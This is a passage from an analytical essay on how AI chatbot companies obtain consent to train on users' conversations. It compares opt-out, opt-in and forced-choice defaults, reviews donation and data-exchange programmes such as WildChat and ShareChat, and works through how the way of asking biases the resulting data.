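People may also treat a default as a recommendation. If a company has switched a setting on for everyone, Marta might assume that sensible people leave it on, or that someone has checked that it's safe. This can be reasonable; most people are right to leave their phone's security settings alone. It works less well when the company benefits from the default it chose.

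The remaining explanation is that people judge options as gains or losses from where they already stand, and losses tend to count for more. Suppose a better chatbot is worth 4 to Marta, and keeping her chats out of training is worth 3. If she weighed gains and losses equally, she would agree to training however the company asked. Now suppose she counts losses double. Under an opt-in, her chats start out excluded, so agreeing means losing 6 to gain 4, and she refuses. If the company uses an opt-out instead, her values are the same but her chats start out included, so refusing means losing 8 to gain 3, and she stays in.

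This last mechanism is probably weak for chat logs, because few people see their contribution to a model as something they own and would miss. Not knowing about the choice is likely to matter more. Most people in the UK survey by Malki and colleagues didn't know they could opt out, so they weren't avoiding effort or following a recommendation.

### How strong the effect is

The most famous evidence on defaults comes from organ donation. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% who stayed donors when the default was to donate. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% of them agreed to be donors.

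Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Between about 4% and 28% of people counted as organ donors in four opt-in countries, compared with 86% to nearly 100% in seven opt-out countries.

Critics point out that counting someone as a donor doesn't mean their organs will be donated. Doctors in many opt-out countries still ask the family, and transplants also depend on hospital staff and intensive-care beds. Adam Arshad and colleagues compared 35 countries in 2019 and found 20.3 deceased donors per million people under opt-out and 15.4 under opt-in, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Mirjam Dallacker and colleagues (2024) followed five countries that had switched to opt-out and found no resulting increase in donation rates. Johnson and Goldstein themselves estimated that opt-out raised actual donations by about 16%, far less than the gap in registrations.

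These are good objections to using opt-out to fix organ shortages, but they matter less for chat logs. A registered donor's organs reach a patient only if many other people act, while a log that is available by default can go into a training set without anyone asking Marta or her son again. The registration figures are therefore probably the better comparison for training.

In 2019 Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 experiments on defaults, with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. If half of people would choose an option under an opt-in, an effect of that size would mean roughly three-quarters end up with it under an opt-out. The results varied widely, and defaults had more influence where people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. The published average may be too high, since striking results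 are easier to publish. But it may also understate the effect of a default on a setting three menus deep, because experiments often put the choice directly in front of people.

Apple provided a much larger test in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Until then, apps could generally track people who hadn't found a setting to limit it. Apple's prompt is closer to a forced choice, although people often call it an opt-in. It has two buttons, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow", and neither is preselected.

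Estimates of how many people allow tracking vary widely. Flurry, an analytics company, put the share at about 4% in the United States and 12% worldwide in the first weeks. AppsFlyer, which measures advertising, later reported that nearly half of people who saw the prompt accepted. The two companies covered different apps and periods, which could explain much of the gap. Even by the higher estimate, about half the people asked refused tracking, which had previously been on by default for most of them.

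Forced choice gave nearly the same result as opt-out in Johnson and Goldstein's study of organ donation, but a very different result from opt-out in Apple's prompt about tracking by advertisers. This makes sense if most people approve of organ donation and far fewer approve of tracking. For training on chats, the result could fall anywhere between these two, since the UK and US surveys differ on how much people mind it.

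In the newest study, *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked about 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany for signals that AI companies should not train on their content. This signal is usually in robots.txt, a small file of instructions for the programs that collect web pages. Many site owners don't write the file themselves, because the company that runs their online shop or hosts their site does it for them.

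Between 60% and 95% of a vendor's sites refused AI training when the vendor made refusal the default, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to turn it on themselves. At IdoSell, a Polish platform for online shops, 95.2% of 2,558 shops had the default block. At the website builder Squarespace, which leaves the block off by default, 0.19% of sites had it on.

One platform, Shoptet, seems to have changed its default during the study period. Lawenda looked at archived copies of 25 shops and found that the refusal had appeared on 23 of them between August and September 2026. It's unlikely that the shopkeepers each added it independently in such a short time. When Lawenda opened a trial shop in November, the refusal was already selected.

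The study is observational and concerns scraping of public websites, not chats. Shopkeepers on different platforms may want different things, and some may welcome AI crawlers because they want chatbots to recommend their products. Unlike a chatbot company with an opt-out setting, these vendors refuse training by default on their customers' behalf. This difference makes the comparison more useful, because people seem to leave the setting alone whether it protects them or exposes them. A low opt-out rate at a chatbot company is therefore poor evidence that its users approve.

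No major chatbot provider appears to have published its own participation rate. The nearest figure is from the UK survey, where 7% of users said they had opted out. If everyone else had been on an opt-out service and kept the default setting, participation would have been about 93%. That is a rough guess from 211 people, and it can't be used to estimate participation when Anthropic required its users to choose. Publishing the real figures would be easy for the companies and wouldn't expose anyone's chats.

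### When an interface becomes manipulative

Designers use the term "dark patterns" for interfaces that trick or pressure people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. A default isn't automatically a dark pattern, because every setting needs an initial value. A useful test is whether the design would still work if people noticed and understood it. A preselected "yes" might pass if it sits beside a plain sentence about training, but it fails if it works only because people don't find it.

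Small changes to a consent screen can greatly affect how many people agree. In 2020 Midas Nouwens and colleagues showed different cookie notices to 40 people as they browsed the web. Removing the refusal button from the first screen, so that refusing took more clicks, raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz (2021) offered US adults a dubious identity-protection plan. About 11% accepted when the screen was neutral. About 26% accepted under mild pressure, such as labelling acceptance "recommended" and replacing the plain refusal with "other options". About 42% accepted under more aggressive pressure, which included delays before people could decline. Mild pressure is arguably more worrying for chatbots, because a company can more than double acceptance without making the screen look unreasonable.

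A setting's label can also influence what users choose. King and colleagues object to OpenAI's "Improve the model for everyone", which they call guiltshaming, because it makes refusing seem like letting other people down. The label is partly true, since other users may well benefit, but it leaves out what the user gives up. "Train on my chats" would be shorter and clearer.

Google's "Keep Activity" label sounds like a setting for chat history, though it doesn't make anyone feel guilty. A user who wanted to keep her history but refuse training would probably leave it on, and a user who had never heard of training would have no reason to suspect that the setting controls it. Google explains this on its help page, but users have to know enough to look there, and the label should have told them much of that.

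The rating exceptions are easy to miss too. According to Christakis, xAI mentions its exception only on a help page, not where users opt out. If the rating buttons came with a notice about the exception and an option to send the rating without the chat, Marta could report a wrong answer about ibuprofen and keep her hospital letter out of training.

Some friction is legitimate, such as asking "Are you sure?" before deleting years of chats that the user can't get back. Opting out of training is easy to reverse, so there's no similar reason to slow it down. If anything, a company should ask for confirmation when a user opts in, because that is harder to undo.

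### The case for each design

The main argument for opt-out is that it produces far more data, from more kinds of people. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* argues that real consumer conversations are broader and more diverse than other training data, and that models can learn colloquial phrases and local references from them. A speaker of a small language might get a better chatbot because thousands of others never changed the default setting. Under opt-in, that improvement might not happen, depending on who agreed.

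Defenders of opt-out can add that refusing is easy. On ChatGPT it takes a few taps, and the user keeps every chat. If most people don't mind training, it seems wasteful to lose their data under opt-in because they never opened a menu, when the minority who do mind can easily opt out.

This argument is strongest where people know about the setting and lose nothing by using it. ChatGPT meets the second condition, Gemini meets neither very well, and Meta's policies, as King's team read them, gave no clear way to refuse. The few taps are also the smallest part of the effort, because a user first has to learn that the company trains on chats, that she can refuse, and which of several controls to use.

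The need for volume may also be overstated. Large companies already discard many of the logs they collect. If only 5% of ChatGPT's 700 million users in August 2025 had opted in, that would still have been 35 million people. Low opt-in could hurt a smaller company, or one collecting data in a rare language, much more. For a large company, the stronger worry is that the people who opt in would be unlike its other users, and more data from the same sort of people wouldn't fix that.

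The argument for opt-in is that silence is not agreement, and a person can't agree to something she has never heard of. So few people know about the training setting that it's hard to argue their silence amounts to consent in the ordinary sense. Whether the law already requires opt-in is a separate question. King and colleagues want lawmakers to require it for training, and say that companies should never include children by default.

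An opt-in system leaves out some people who would have agreed to contribute, while an opt-out system includes some who would have refused. The second mistake is much harder to correct. If a user would have agreed but never saw the question, the company can ask her next month and will have lost only a month of chats. If she would have refused, the company may already have trained a model on her chats, and changing the setting won't remove what the model learned. For this reason, the default should probably be opt-in.

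One weakness of opt-in is that almost nobody looks for a setting that gives them no immediate benefit. The owners in Lawenda's study rarely switched on a refusal that might have protected their own content, so there is little reason to expect people to look for a way to donate theirs. If the setting is hard to find, a very low participation rate under opt-in would be as poor a measure of people's wishes as a very high rate under opt-out.

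A forced choice with nothing preselected avoids much of this. Lawenda suggests a similar prompt for website owners because it records an explicit decision. Forced choices interrupt people, and some will click the nearest button to get back to what they were doing. But a chatbot needs to show the prompt only once, perhaps with a reminder when its practices change, and two equally prominent buttons would at least stop careless clicks from all counting as "yes".

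Anthropic came fairly close to a forced choice in 2025. It interrupted users to ask whether it could train on their conversations, and let them refuse without losing their history. If it had left the toggle unset instead of on, each contributor would have had to choose "yes". The company might have collected fewer logs, but much of the difference would have come from people who had never decided to contribute.

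## Programmes for donating logs on purpose

Some programmes collect logs only from people who actively share them. Researchers and companies often call this "donation", but they use the word for at least four different arrangements.

Suppose Marta's conversation about ibuprofen ends up in a public dataset. She might have given it to a project that explained its purpose. She might have used a free chatbot whose owner asked for her chats in return, or she might have sold the conversation through an app. Or she might have posted a link so her son could read the advice, and a stranger might have copied the page.

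Most of these cases differ in whether the user could have had the service without sharing her log, and whether she knew what the collector would do with it.

| Arrangement | Could the person have had the service anyway? | Did they know the purpose? | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | Yes | Yes | No payment |
| Access-for-data exchange | No, or only at a higher price | Yes, if they read the terms | Free or cheaper use |
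| Paid sale | Yes | Often only in outline | Money |
| Collection of public links | Yes | No | No payment |

Access matters because someone who would lose the chatbot by refusing may agree just to keep using it. Purpose also matters, since a person who agrees to show a chat to their son hasn't agreed to let someone train a model on it. Strictly speaking, only a gift is data donation, though people can also validly consent to a fair exchange or sale.

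### Gifts

*The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a Chrome extension that copies people's chatbot conversations into a public dataset. The team built it because companies can learn from their users' chats while outside researchers mostly can't. It works with ChatGPT and two common interfaces for other models.

People who install the ShareLM extension accept its terms and get a random ID, without creating an account. They can choose to add their age, gender and country. A thin banner above each supported chat tells them that the extension is recording and has a button to stop it. Each conversation stays on the user's own computer for 24 hours, during which the user can reread, rate or delete it. Conversations that haven't been deleted then go to the project's server. A script removes names, addresses and phone numbers, and the team publishes the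 rest under an open licence.

The delay is a good idea, since people often realise only afterwards that they typed something private. But ShareLM is opt-in when someone installs it and opt-out from then on. If someone installed it to share recipes and months later asked about their kidneys, that conversation would go into the dataset unless they noticed the banner or checked the list within a day. The designers chose this so that people wouldn't have to press a button for every chat. In their trial, five of the ten participants said they had used the list to rate or delete conversations. Uploading only the chats that users had ticked would be safer, but would presumably collect far fewer.

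The ShareLM collection holds more than 2.3 million conversations with over 40 models. Most of the conversations come from datasets that other teams had already published, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues write that the extension still has few users.

OpenAssistant attracted many more volunteers, but they wrote new conversations for the project rather than donating logs of their chats with an AI. LAION, a German non-profit, started the project in 2022, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 people contributed through a website that told them they were building a public dataset. One volunteer would write a question, another would answer it as the assistant, and others would rank the answers. They produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and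 461,292 quality ratings, which the team released under a permissive licence.

Volunteers also did much of the checking by flagging spam, hate speech and personal information. Human moderators reviewed the flagged messages and could delete them. Points and leaderboards rewarded people for useful work. Writing questions was so popular that a lottery decided which ones to continue, and 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations contained only an opening question.

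OpenAssistant passes both parts of the test easily. Nobody had to contribute to use a chatbot, and the website existed to build the dataset. Contributors also risked less, because a volunteer can make up a question about ibuprofen without revealing anything about her own health. But people wrote both sides of these conversations, so they aren't interaction logs, and invented questions are weaker evidence of what people ask when they need help.

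### Free use in return for logs

WildChat, run by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, gave people free access to OpenAI's models, without an account, if they let the researchers publish their chats. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers asked for consent twice. On the first screen, they explained that they would collect conversations and technical details, use them for research, service improvement and product development, and keep them as long as necessary, and that they might publish them. A pop-up then asked the user to agree to a single sentence, "my data may be published or shared". The chat opened only after the user clicked "OK".

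This is much clearer than a toggle underneath new terms of service, because the second step highlights what people would most want to know. But the purpose is still very broad, since "product development" by unnamed third parties could include training a commercial chatbot.

Before publication, the WildChat team used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers in ten languages. They replaced each IP address with a scrambled code but kept the user's country and state. Some personal information remained. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that other researchers alerted the team, who took steps to remove it.

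The first full release contained 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses and used the institute's own licence. The version that runs to July 2025 uses ODC-By, which lets anyone reuse the data, including commercially, if they credit the source. Someone who clicked "OK" in 2023 agreed to publication but couldn't have known which licence would apply later.

The later version is also harder to measure. It is called WildChat-4.8M, but its public files leave out conversations that filters flagged as toxic, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026). *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) started from about 3.2 million conversations and found huge spikes in daily traffic late in the period. It used only chats from before September 2024 to avoid most of this activity, which didn't look like conversation. Some of WildChat's growth therefore probably came from software using a free model, and the number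 of people who agreed to share is less certain than the headline figure suggests.

WildChat users' access to ChatGPT elsewhere depended on where they lived and what they could pay. Someone in Ohio could have used the free version of ChatGPT, but would have had to pay for GPT-4. About 30% of users' IP addresses were in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that free access may also have attracted people with lower incomes. All of these people clicked the same two buttons to agree, but agreement is weaker evidence that someone was willing to have their conversations published if they had no easy alternative.

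Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) also offered free access to chatbots in exchange for conversations, but their request for consent was weaker, since visitors only had to accept the website's terms of use. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* describes the million conversations they collected from about 210,000 IP addresses between April and August 2023. Visitors could chat with one of 25 models or compare two side by side, and the team published rankings of the models to keep people interested. The researchers tried to remove conversations containing personal information but kept unsafe ones so that others could study them.

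Few people read such terms, so it's hard to know how many of these visitors understood that the team might publish their chats. But most of them probably needed the site less than some WildChat users needed WildChat. Almost half of the visitors' conversations were with one open model, Vicuna-13B, and fewer than 1% were with GPT-4.

The purpose of an exchange can also change after people have contributed. Chatbot Arena, the part of the website where people compare answers, began as a university project and became a company, LMArena, in 2025. Someone who rated answers in 2023 to help academics might not have minded, but nobody could have asked them about the company then because it didn't exist yet.

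The French culture ministry runs a similar exchange called compar:IA. People put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer, and compar:IA publishes conversations for others to use. *Worth the Wait?* draws on its records from March to May 2026.

The programmes that collected millions of real logs gave people a chatbot in return. This isn't surprising, since a free chatbot is immediately useful, unlike a better dataset. A programme that offers nothing in return would probably have to make donating real logs almost effortless, for instance by asking users at the end of a chat whether they would like to donate it.

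### Discounts for developers

OpenAI offers free tokens to developers who build products on its API, in exchange for sharing their traffic. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* sets out the terms as of September 2026. Eligible organisations get up to 1 million free tokens a day on a group of larger models and up to 10 million on a group of smaller ones. (A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.) Organisations in the two lowest usage tiers get a quarter of those amounts. At that time, the offer covered models up to GPT-5.6.

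OpenAI introduced the programme in December 2024 and planned to end it the following April, but announced an extension in *Good News! Extended*. Only an owner of the organisation's account can turn sharing on, for all or some projects, and they can turn it off at any time. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice before it ends the free tokens. It also offers up to seven free evaluation runs a week to organisations that share their evaluations.

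An organisation that refuses can still use the same models at the normal price, so it has a real choice, but the people whose words it shares may not have one. Suppose Marta uses a small app that reminds her to take her lisinopril and answers questions about it. If the app's maker opts in, it gets free tokens in exchange for sharing Marta's questions with OpenAI. OpenAI requires the organisation to confirm that it has the appropriate permissions, and asks it not to include sensitive data. But Marta still has to rely on the app's maker to ask her, and the maker saves money if she doesn't object.

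A fairer version would require the app to ask its own users for consent and apply the discount only to traffic from those who agreed.

### Paid sales

Some apps pay people for their conversations. One of the best known, Neon, bought recordings of phone calls rather than chatbot logs. In September 2025 it was offering users up to 30 cents a minute and intended to sell the recordings to AI companies. The news site TechCrunch then found a security flaw that exposed users' phone numbers, recordings and transcripts to other users, and Neon took its service offline.

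A sale can pass both parts of the test. Marta could use her chatbot whether or not she sold her chats, and a careful marketplace could tell her who was buying them and why. But a marketplace that buys chats before it has customers for them can't tell her much more than that they're for "AI training", which is about as vague as "improve our models".

Many people seem to object less to the sale of their data than to getting nothing for it. Berke, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users*, asked 6,325 people whether Amazon should be able to sell their purchase data. About 47% said no and 3% to 4% said yes unconditionally, but more than 45% said yes if they got part of the profit. People who sell their data still need to be told what they are agreeing to, just as donors do. A larger payment may also put more pressure on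 someone who needs the money.

### Conversations that people had already made public

ShareGPT was a browser extension that turned a ChatGPT conversation into a web page with its own link. According to Don-Yehiya and colleagues, it collected more than 400,000 conversations, and about 90,000 of them became a published dataset before the service closed the interface for accessing them. Users had to press a button to share each conversation, but many presumably did so to show someone a funny or useful answer.

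Researchers trained the chatbot Vicuna on conversations that people had shared on ShareGPT for their own reasons. Vicuna then became the default model on the website that collected LMSYS-Chat-1M, where it attracted hundreds of thousands more conversations. ShareGPT's users had chosen to publish their chats, but they could do so without deciding whether to allow training on them.

*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to chatbots' own "share" buttons. The team collected 142,808 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude between April 2023 and October 2025. They searched the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, for addresses in each service's format for shared chats. Software then opened each page and copied the messages, along with any source links and visible reasoning. The dataset is public, and the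 team continues to add to it.

The researchers had approval from an ethics board, but nobody asked the people who wrote the conversations for consent. The researchers removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details with the same software that WildChat used, and had a language model check the results.

Yan and colleagues see an advantage in using conversations that people shared only after writing them. People who know that researchers will read their chats may behave differently, and these users didn't have that audience in mind. This is a reasonable scientific point, although the sample still depends on which chats people choose to share. But the advantage relies on users not knowing about the dataset, which also weakens the claim that they consented to the collection.

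The best defence of collecting public links is that anyone who posts one should expect strangers to read it. This argument is stronger for a link posted on a popular forum than for one that Marta emailed to her son and that he pasted somewhere public. People also misjudge how public a shared chat is. In the summer of 2025, shared ChatGPT conversations began appearing in Google's search results, and OpenAI removed the option that had made them discoverable, saying it made accidental sharing too easy.

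A public link to a conversation is decent evidence that the person who shared it was willing to let others read it, but not that they were willing to let a company train on it. Chatbot companies could ask for that permission on new links by adding an unticked box to the share window, labelled "Others may use this chat to train AI."

### Exporting a chat history and donating it

Researchers can also obtain real logs with consent by asking people to donate them. Many services let people download a copy of their data, and the GDPR gives people in Europe a right to one. Donors request the export, remove whatever they want to keep private while the file is still on their own device, and upload the rest.

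Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, used exports to collect 138,231 conversations from 300 ChatGPT users, covering December 2022 to January 2026. They recruited people who had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, told them about the risks, and guided them through the request. (About half lived in the United States, where the GDPR right generally doesn't apply, but OpenAI offers the export there too.)

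A ChatGPT export contains several files. The team required the one with the conversations and made others optional, including ratings, shared links, and uploaded documents and images. They didn't collect the file with the user's name, email address and phone number. They keep the data on secure servers, don't share it with third parties, and will delete it within three years of the project's end.

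Leaving out the profile file helps, but the conversations alone can easily identify someone. Health was the most common topic in the dataset, at about 10%. Participants gave an average of 461 conversations each, and few people would reread that many before uploading them. Marta might remember her question about ibuprofen but forget one she asked two years earlier about her son's divorce.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, gave participants more help with checking their chats before donating them. They studied users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, often about very intimate matters. The team built a Chrome extension that exported a participant's chats and let them review and redact the text, all on their own device, before submitting it. Participants could also choose which conversations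 to donate. Of the 1,131 people who completed the survey, 237 donated chats, totalling 464,687 messages.

Karnam and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label their participants' conversations. Zhang's team first summarised each chat session with a model on their own server, then used GPT-4o to classify the summaries. This takes more work but sends less of the donors' text to an outside company.

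Researchers call both of these donations, but both teams paid for the logs. Karnam's team paid $5 for a conversation history, or about one cent per conversation. Zhang's team paid a $20 bonus, or about $1 per chat session. The payments compensated people for taking part in a study, so they aren't market prices, but they show that a long and very personal record can cost little.

Both projects aimed to study how people use chatbots rather than to train one, but a training programme could copy much of what they did. It could ask for separate consent to use conversations, uploaded files and ratings, leave out account details, and let people remove passages before anything left their device. It could also set a date for deleting the stored logs, though this wouldn't remove what a trained model had already learned from them.

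A chatbot company wouldn't need the export, because it already has the logs. It could show Marta a list of her chats with none selected, flag the ones that mention health or other people, and train only on those she ticked. Exports are more useful to other organisations. Marta could use one to give her ChatGPT history to a hospital or university building a better medical chatbot, without asking OpenAI to run the programme.

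Collectors who use a company's export tool depend on the company to keep it available. Berke and colleagues had to stop collecting Amazon purchase histories in March 2023, when Amazon took down the page used to export them.

### What payment and transparency do to sharing

By then Berke's team had run one of the largest experiments on real requests for personal data. Any donation programme has to decide whether to pay people and whether to show them exactly what they are giving. The experiment tested both, though it used shopping data rather than chats.

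Each participant downloaded several years of Amazon purchases and loaded the file into a survey page. Software in the browser removed everything except seven fields, including the date, price, product name and US state of delivery. Nothing left the participant's computer unless they clicked "Consent to share". Participants earned $1.50 for the survey whether they shared or not. Because everyone had already loaded the file before deciding, a refusal meant the person didn't want to share, rather than that they had given up on the download.

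The researchers randomly varied how they asked participants to share data. Half of the participants saw every row they would be sharing, while the others saw only the field names. Participants also got a plain request, an appeal to help create a public good, or the offer of a bonus of 5, 20 or 50 cents for sharing.

Overall, 79.4% of people shared their data. With a plain request and no view of the data, 76.5% did. A 50-cent bonus raised this to 83.0%. A 20-cent bonus combined with a view of the data had about the same effect (83.4%), so showing people their data was worth roughly as much as another 30 cents. With both the 50-cent bonus and the full view, 88.8% shared. The 5-cent bonus and the appeal to the public good had no clear effect by themselves.

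Showing people their data got more of them to agree to share it, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask honestly. But the 79.4% figure is a poor guide to how many ordinary Amazon customers would share. The participants were paid survey workers who already knew the study would ask for their purchase history, and people who disliked the idea could drop out beforehand.

Transparency might also work differently for chats. A list of batteries and shampoo may reassure people that they have little to hide, whereas Marta might open her history, see the letter from her kidney clinic, and decide not to share anything. Berke and colleagues cite an earlier study in which telling people how a company would process their data raised the price they wanted for it by at least 35%. If showing people their chats lowered participation, that would be a reason to do it, because those who changed their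 minds would otherwise have agreed to something they didn't want.

The researchers did not find that payment affected poorer participants differently. This is reassuring only for very small sums, because they had capped the bonus at 50 cents to avoid pressuring people who needed money. A programme that offered $50 for a chat history would need separate evidence that the payment did not pressure poorer people.

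The experiment also showed that people underestimate how much money will affect their decision. The researchers asked those who refused whether they would hypothetically share for a larger bonus. Extra money had about six times as much effect in the real offers as in the hypothetical ones. A survey asking people how much they would want for their chatbot logs could therefore badly underestimate how many would accept a small payment.

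Participants also cared who would use their data. While 58% approved of researchers using purchase histories, half disapproved of the US Census Bureau using them to supplement its surveys. Both are arguably public purposes, so "for the public good" may be too vague even when people are donating their data. A donation programme should name the organisations that will receive the logs, and ask donors again before adding a different kind of organisation.

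## How the way of asking changes the data

A company that changes its consent screen may get fewer logs, logs from different people, or logs from people who act differently because they know their chats may be used for training. These effects are easy to confuse. Suppose a chatbot gets worse at medical questions after the company switches to opt-in. The company may have too few medical chats. Or it may have plenty from healthy people and hardly any from patients, or patients may have stopped mentioning their diagnoses. Collecting more logs in the same way would fix only the shortage.

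### Whose logs arrive

A group's share of the contributors depends on its size and on how readily its members take part:

share of group g = (population share of g × participation rate of g) / (the sum of the same product over all groups)

Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users are cautious about privacy. (All the numbers here are invented.) Under opt-out, 60% of the cautious users and 95% of the others take part. The cautious users contribute 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 and the others 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, so cautious users make up 0.12 / 0.88, or 13.6%, of the dataset. Under opt-in, only 2% of the cautious users and 10% of the others take part.

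| | Cautious users who take part | Other users who take part | All users who take part | Cautious share of contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 60% | 95% | 88% | 13.6% |
| Opt-in | 2% | 10% | 8.4% | 4.8% |

Both designs reduce the cautious group's share below 20%, but opt-in reduces it much more. The mix depends only on the ratio between the two groups' participation rates, not on overall participation, so an opt-in that attracted 6% of cautious users and 9.5% of the others would give exactly the same mix as the opt-out, with a tenth of the data.

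The formula counts people, but a training set consists of chats. If cautious users also wrote half as many chats each as other users, their share of the logs under opt-in would be 2.4% rather than 4.8%.

A second formula gives the resulting error in any average:

average among contributors − average among all users = share who don't take part × (average among contributors − average among everyone else)

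Suppose 30% of cautious users' chats are about health, compared with 10% of other users' chats, and everyone chats equally often. Health chats would make up 14% of all chats, but 12.7% of the opt-out dataset and 11.0% of the opt-in dataset.

The error in the measured share of chats about health is the proportion of users missing from the data multiplied by the difference between them and the users who remain. Under opt-out, 23.3% of the chats of people who leave are about health, against 12.7% for those who stay, but only 12% of users leave, so the error is 0.12 × 10.6, or about 1.3 percentage points. Under opt-in, contributors differ from everyone else by only 3.3 points, but 91.6% of users are missing, so the error is about 3 points. The error doesn't depend on the number of logs, so a company with ten million logs from an unrepresentative mix of users should expect the same error as one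 with ten thousand logs from the same mix.

### Evidence from medical records

Chatbot companies haven't published the figures needed for these formulas. Medical researchers have had this problem for decades, and hospitals often know something about the patients who didn't agree. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies on reusing health records and found just one that compared opt-in and opt-out directly. In that study, Australian researchers who wanted to link children's vaccination records to hospital records randomly assigned 1,129 mothers to opt-in or opt-out. Under opt-in 21% agreed, and under opt-out 96% stayed in.

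In the opt-in group, mothers with a university education were 3.4 times as likely to agree as those who had left school by about 16. Mothers in the highest income band were twice as likely to agree as those in the lowest. In the opt-out group, neither education nor income made a significant difference. This fits the idea that opt-in skews the sample more than opt-out does, but only 25 mothers opted out, too few to learn much about them. The Australian team also didn't test whether the bias differed significantly between the two procedures.

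Opt-in requests can get high participation, but the results vary widely. Consent rates in the review's opt-in studies ranged from 19% to 99%. On average, about 86% of people agreed when asked in person or by phone, compared with 57% when asked by post. The studies differed in many other ways, so the method doesn't explain the whole gap. A clear question inside a chatbot is probably closer to asking in person than to sending a letter, and a toggle three menus deep is worse at getting consent than either.

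The bias doesn't always run in the same direction, so developers can't easily allow for it. Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues (2023), in *REPRESENT*, studied 44,819 patients whom the Geneva University Hospitals had asked by post for permission to use their records. Only 23% signed. Compared with people who never replied, signers were older and had more illnesses, and 7.6% of them had cancer, against 4.2%. But people with dementia or drug problems were less likely to sign. A New Zealand breast cancer register in the review by de Man and colleagues had nearly the opposite problem. About 90% of patients agreed, but 13% of those missing had cancer that had spread, compared with 3% of those who agreed. By the second formula, the register would put the share of such patients at 3% when the true figure was about 4%, an error of a quarter even though nearly everyone joined.

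Signing rates in Geneva also varied by language. About 29% of French speakers signed the form, compared with only 15% of patients for whom the hospital had no translation in their language. A chatbot company could easily make a similar mistake by writing its consent screen carefully in English and translating it badly into other languages. It would then lose data in the languages where its model most needs improvement.

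Opt-out has its own problems, which can quickly get worse when people lose trust. In May 2021 the UK government announced a central database of English patients' GP records, and campaigners urged people to opt out. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, report that 1.34 million people did so in one month, raising the total from 2.8% to 5.0% of registered patients. The rate was highest among people in their thirties, higher among women than men, and ranged from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham. Most people didn't opt back in. The rate was 5.6% in July 2025, according to *Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation*.

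An opt-out rate of five percent is harmless for most averages, but Tazare and colleagues worry more about false patterns. They describe a study of anxiety and a rare cancer that have no connection. If each condition affects whether people opt out, the remaining records can show a link that doesn't exist.

The same could happen with chats. Suppose a chatbot gives bad answers in 20% of chats, whatever the topic. Users let the company keep 50% of health chats with a bad answer, 80% of other health chats, 80% of non-health chats with a bad answer, and 95% of the rest. In the logs the company keeps, the chatbot seems to give bad answers in 13.5% of health chats and 17.4% of other chats. A developer checking these logs for weak spots would wrongly conclude that the chatbot handles health better than other topics.

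### Evidence from chats

There is less direct evidence on who shares chatbot logs. The best comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared the Character.AI users who donated chats with those who only answered the survey. Donors had used the service for longer, were more often single, were more willing to tell chatbots personal things, and reported lower well-being.

The paper is inconsistent about heavy users. Its main text on selection describes donors as more intensive users, but the table and its caption show the reverse, and the table is more likely to be right. In the table, each extra point on the intensity scale cut the odds of donating by about 43%. This may be because heavy users have more to hide, or more to read through before donating.

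The donors confided in chatbots but didn't use them very intensively. A developer training a companion chatbot on these logs would see a lot of confiding but too little of the heaviest use, where safety problems might matter most. Having to install an extension probably also put off people less comfortable with computers. These findings come from paid survey workers in the United States, and a company's own one-click prompt might attract a different group.

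People also choose which conversations to share. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) compared 4.3 million conversations from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat and ShareChat. People in the first two datasets shared their chats in return for free access, while those in ShareChat had posted links to particular conversations.

| Dataset | Conversations with political content | Political conversations in which the user takes a position |
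|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 3.3% | 8.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat | 3.9% | 10.6% |
| ShareChat | 18.7% | 27.8% |

Multiplying the two columns gives the share of conversations in which a user states a political position, which is about one in 370 in WildChat and one in 19 in ShareChat. A developer who trained only on shared links could get a model that predicts people will argue about politics far more often than they do.

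Conversation length doesn't explain the gap, although longer conversations are more often political. Among exchanges with a single user message, 16.3% of ShareChat's were political, compared with 2.6% of WildChat's. After Zu adjusted for length, language, topic and type of model, ShareChat's political conversations were still about 12 percentage points more likely than WildChat's to include opinion or argument. The datasets also cover different products and periods, so these differences can't all be attributed to the way of asking. Zu warns against reading any of these figures as estimates for AI users in general.

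### How people behave once they know

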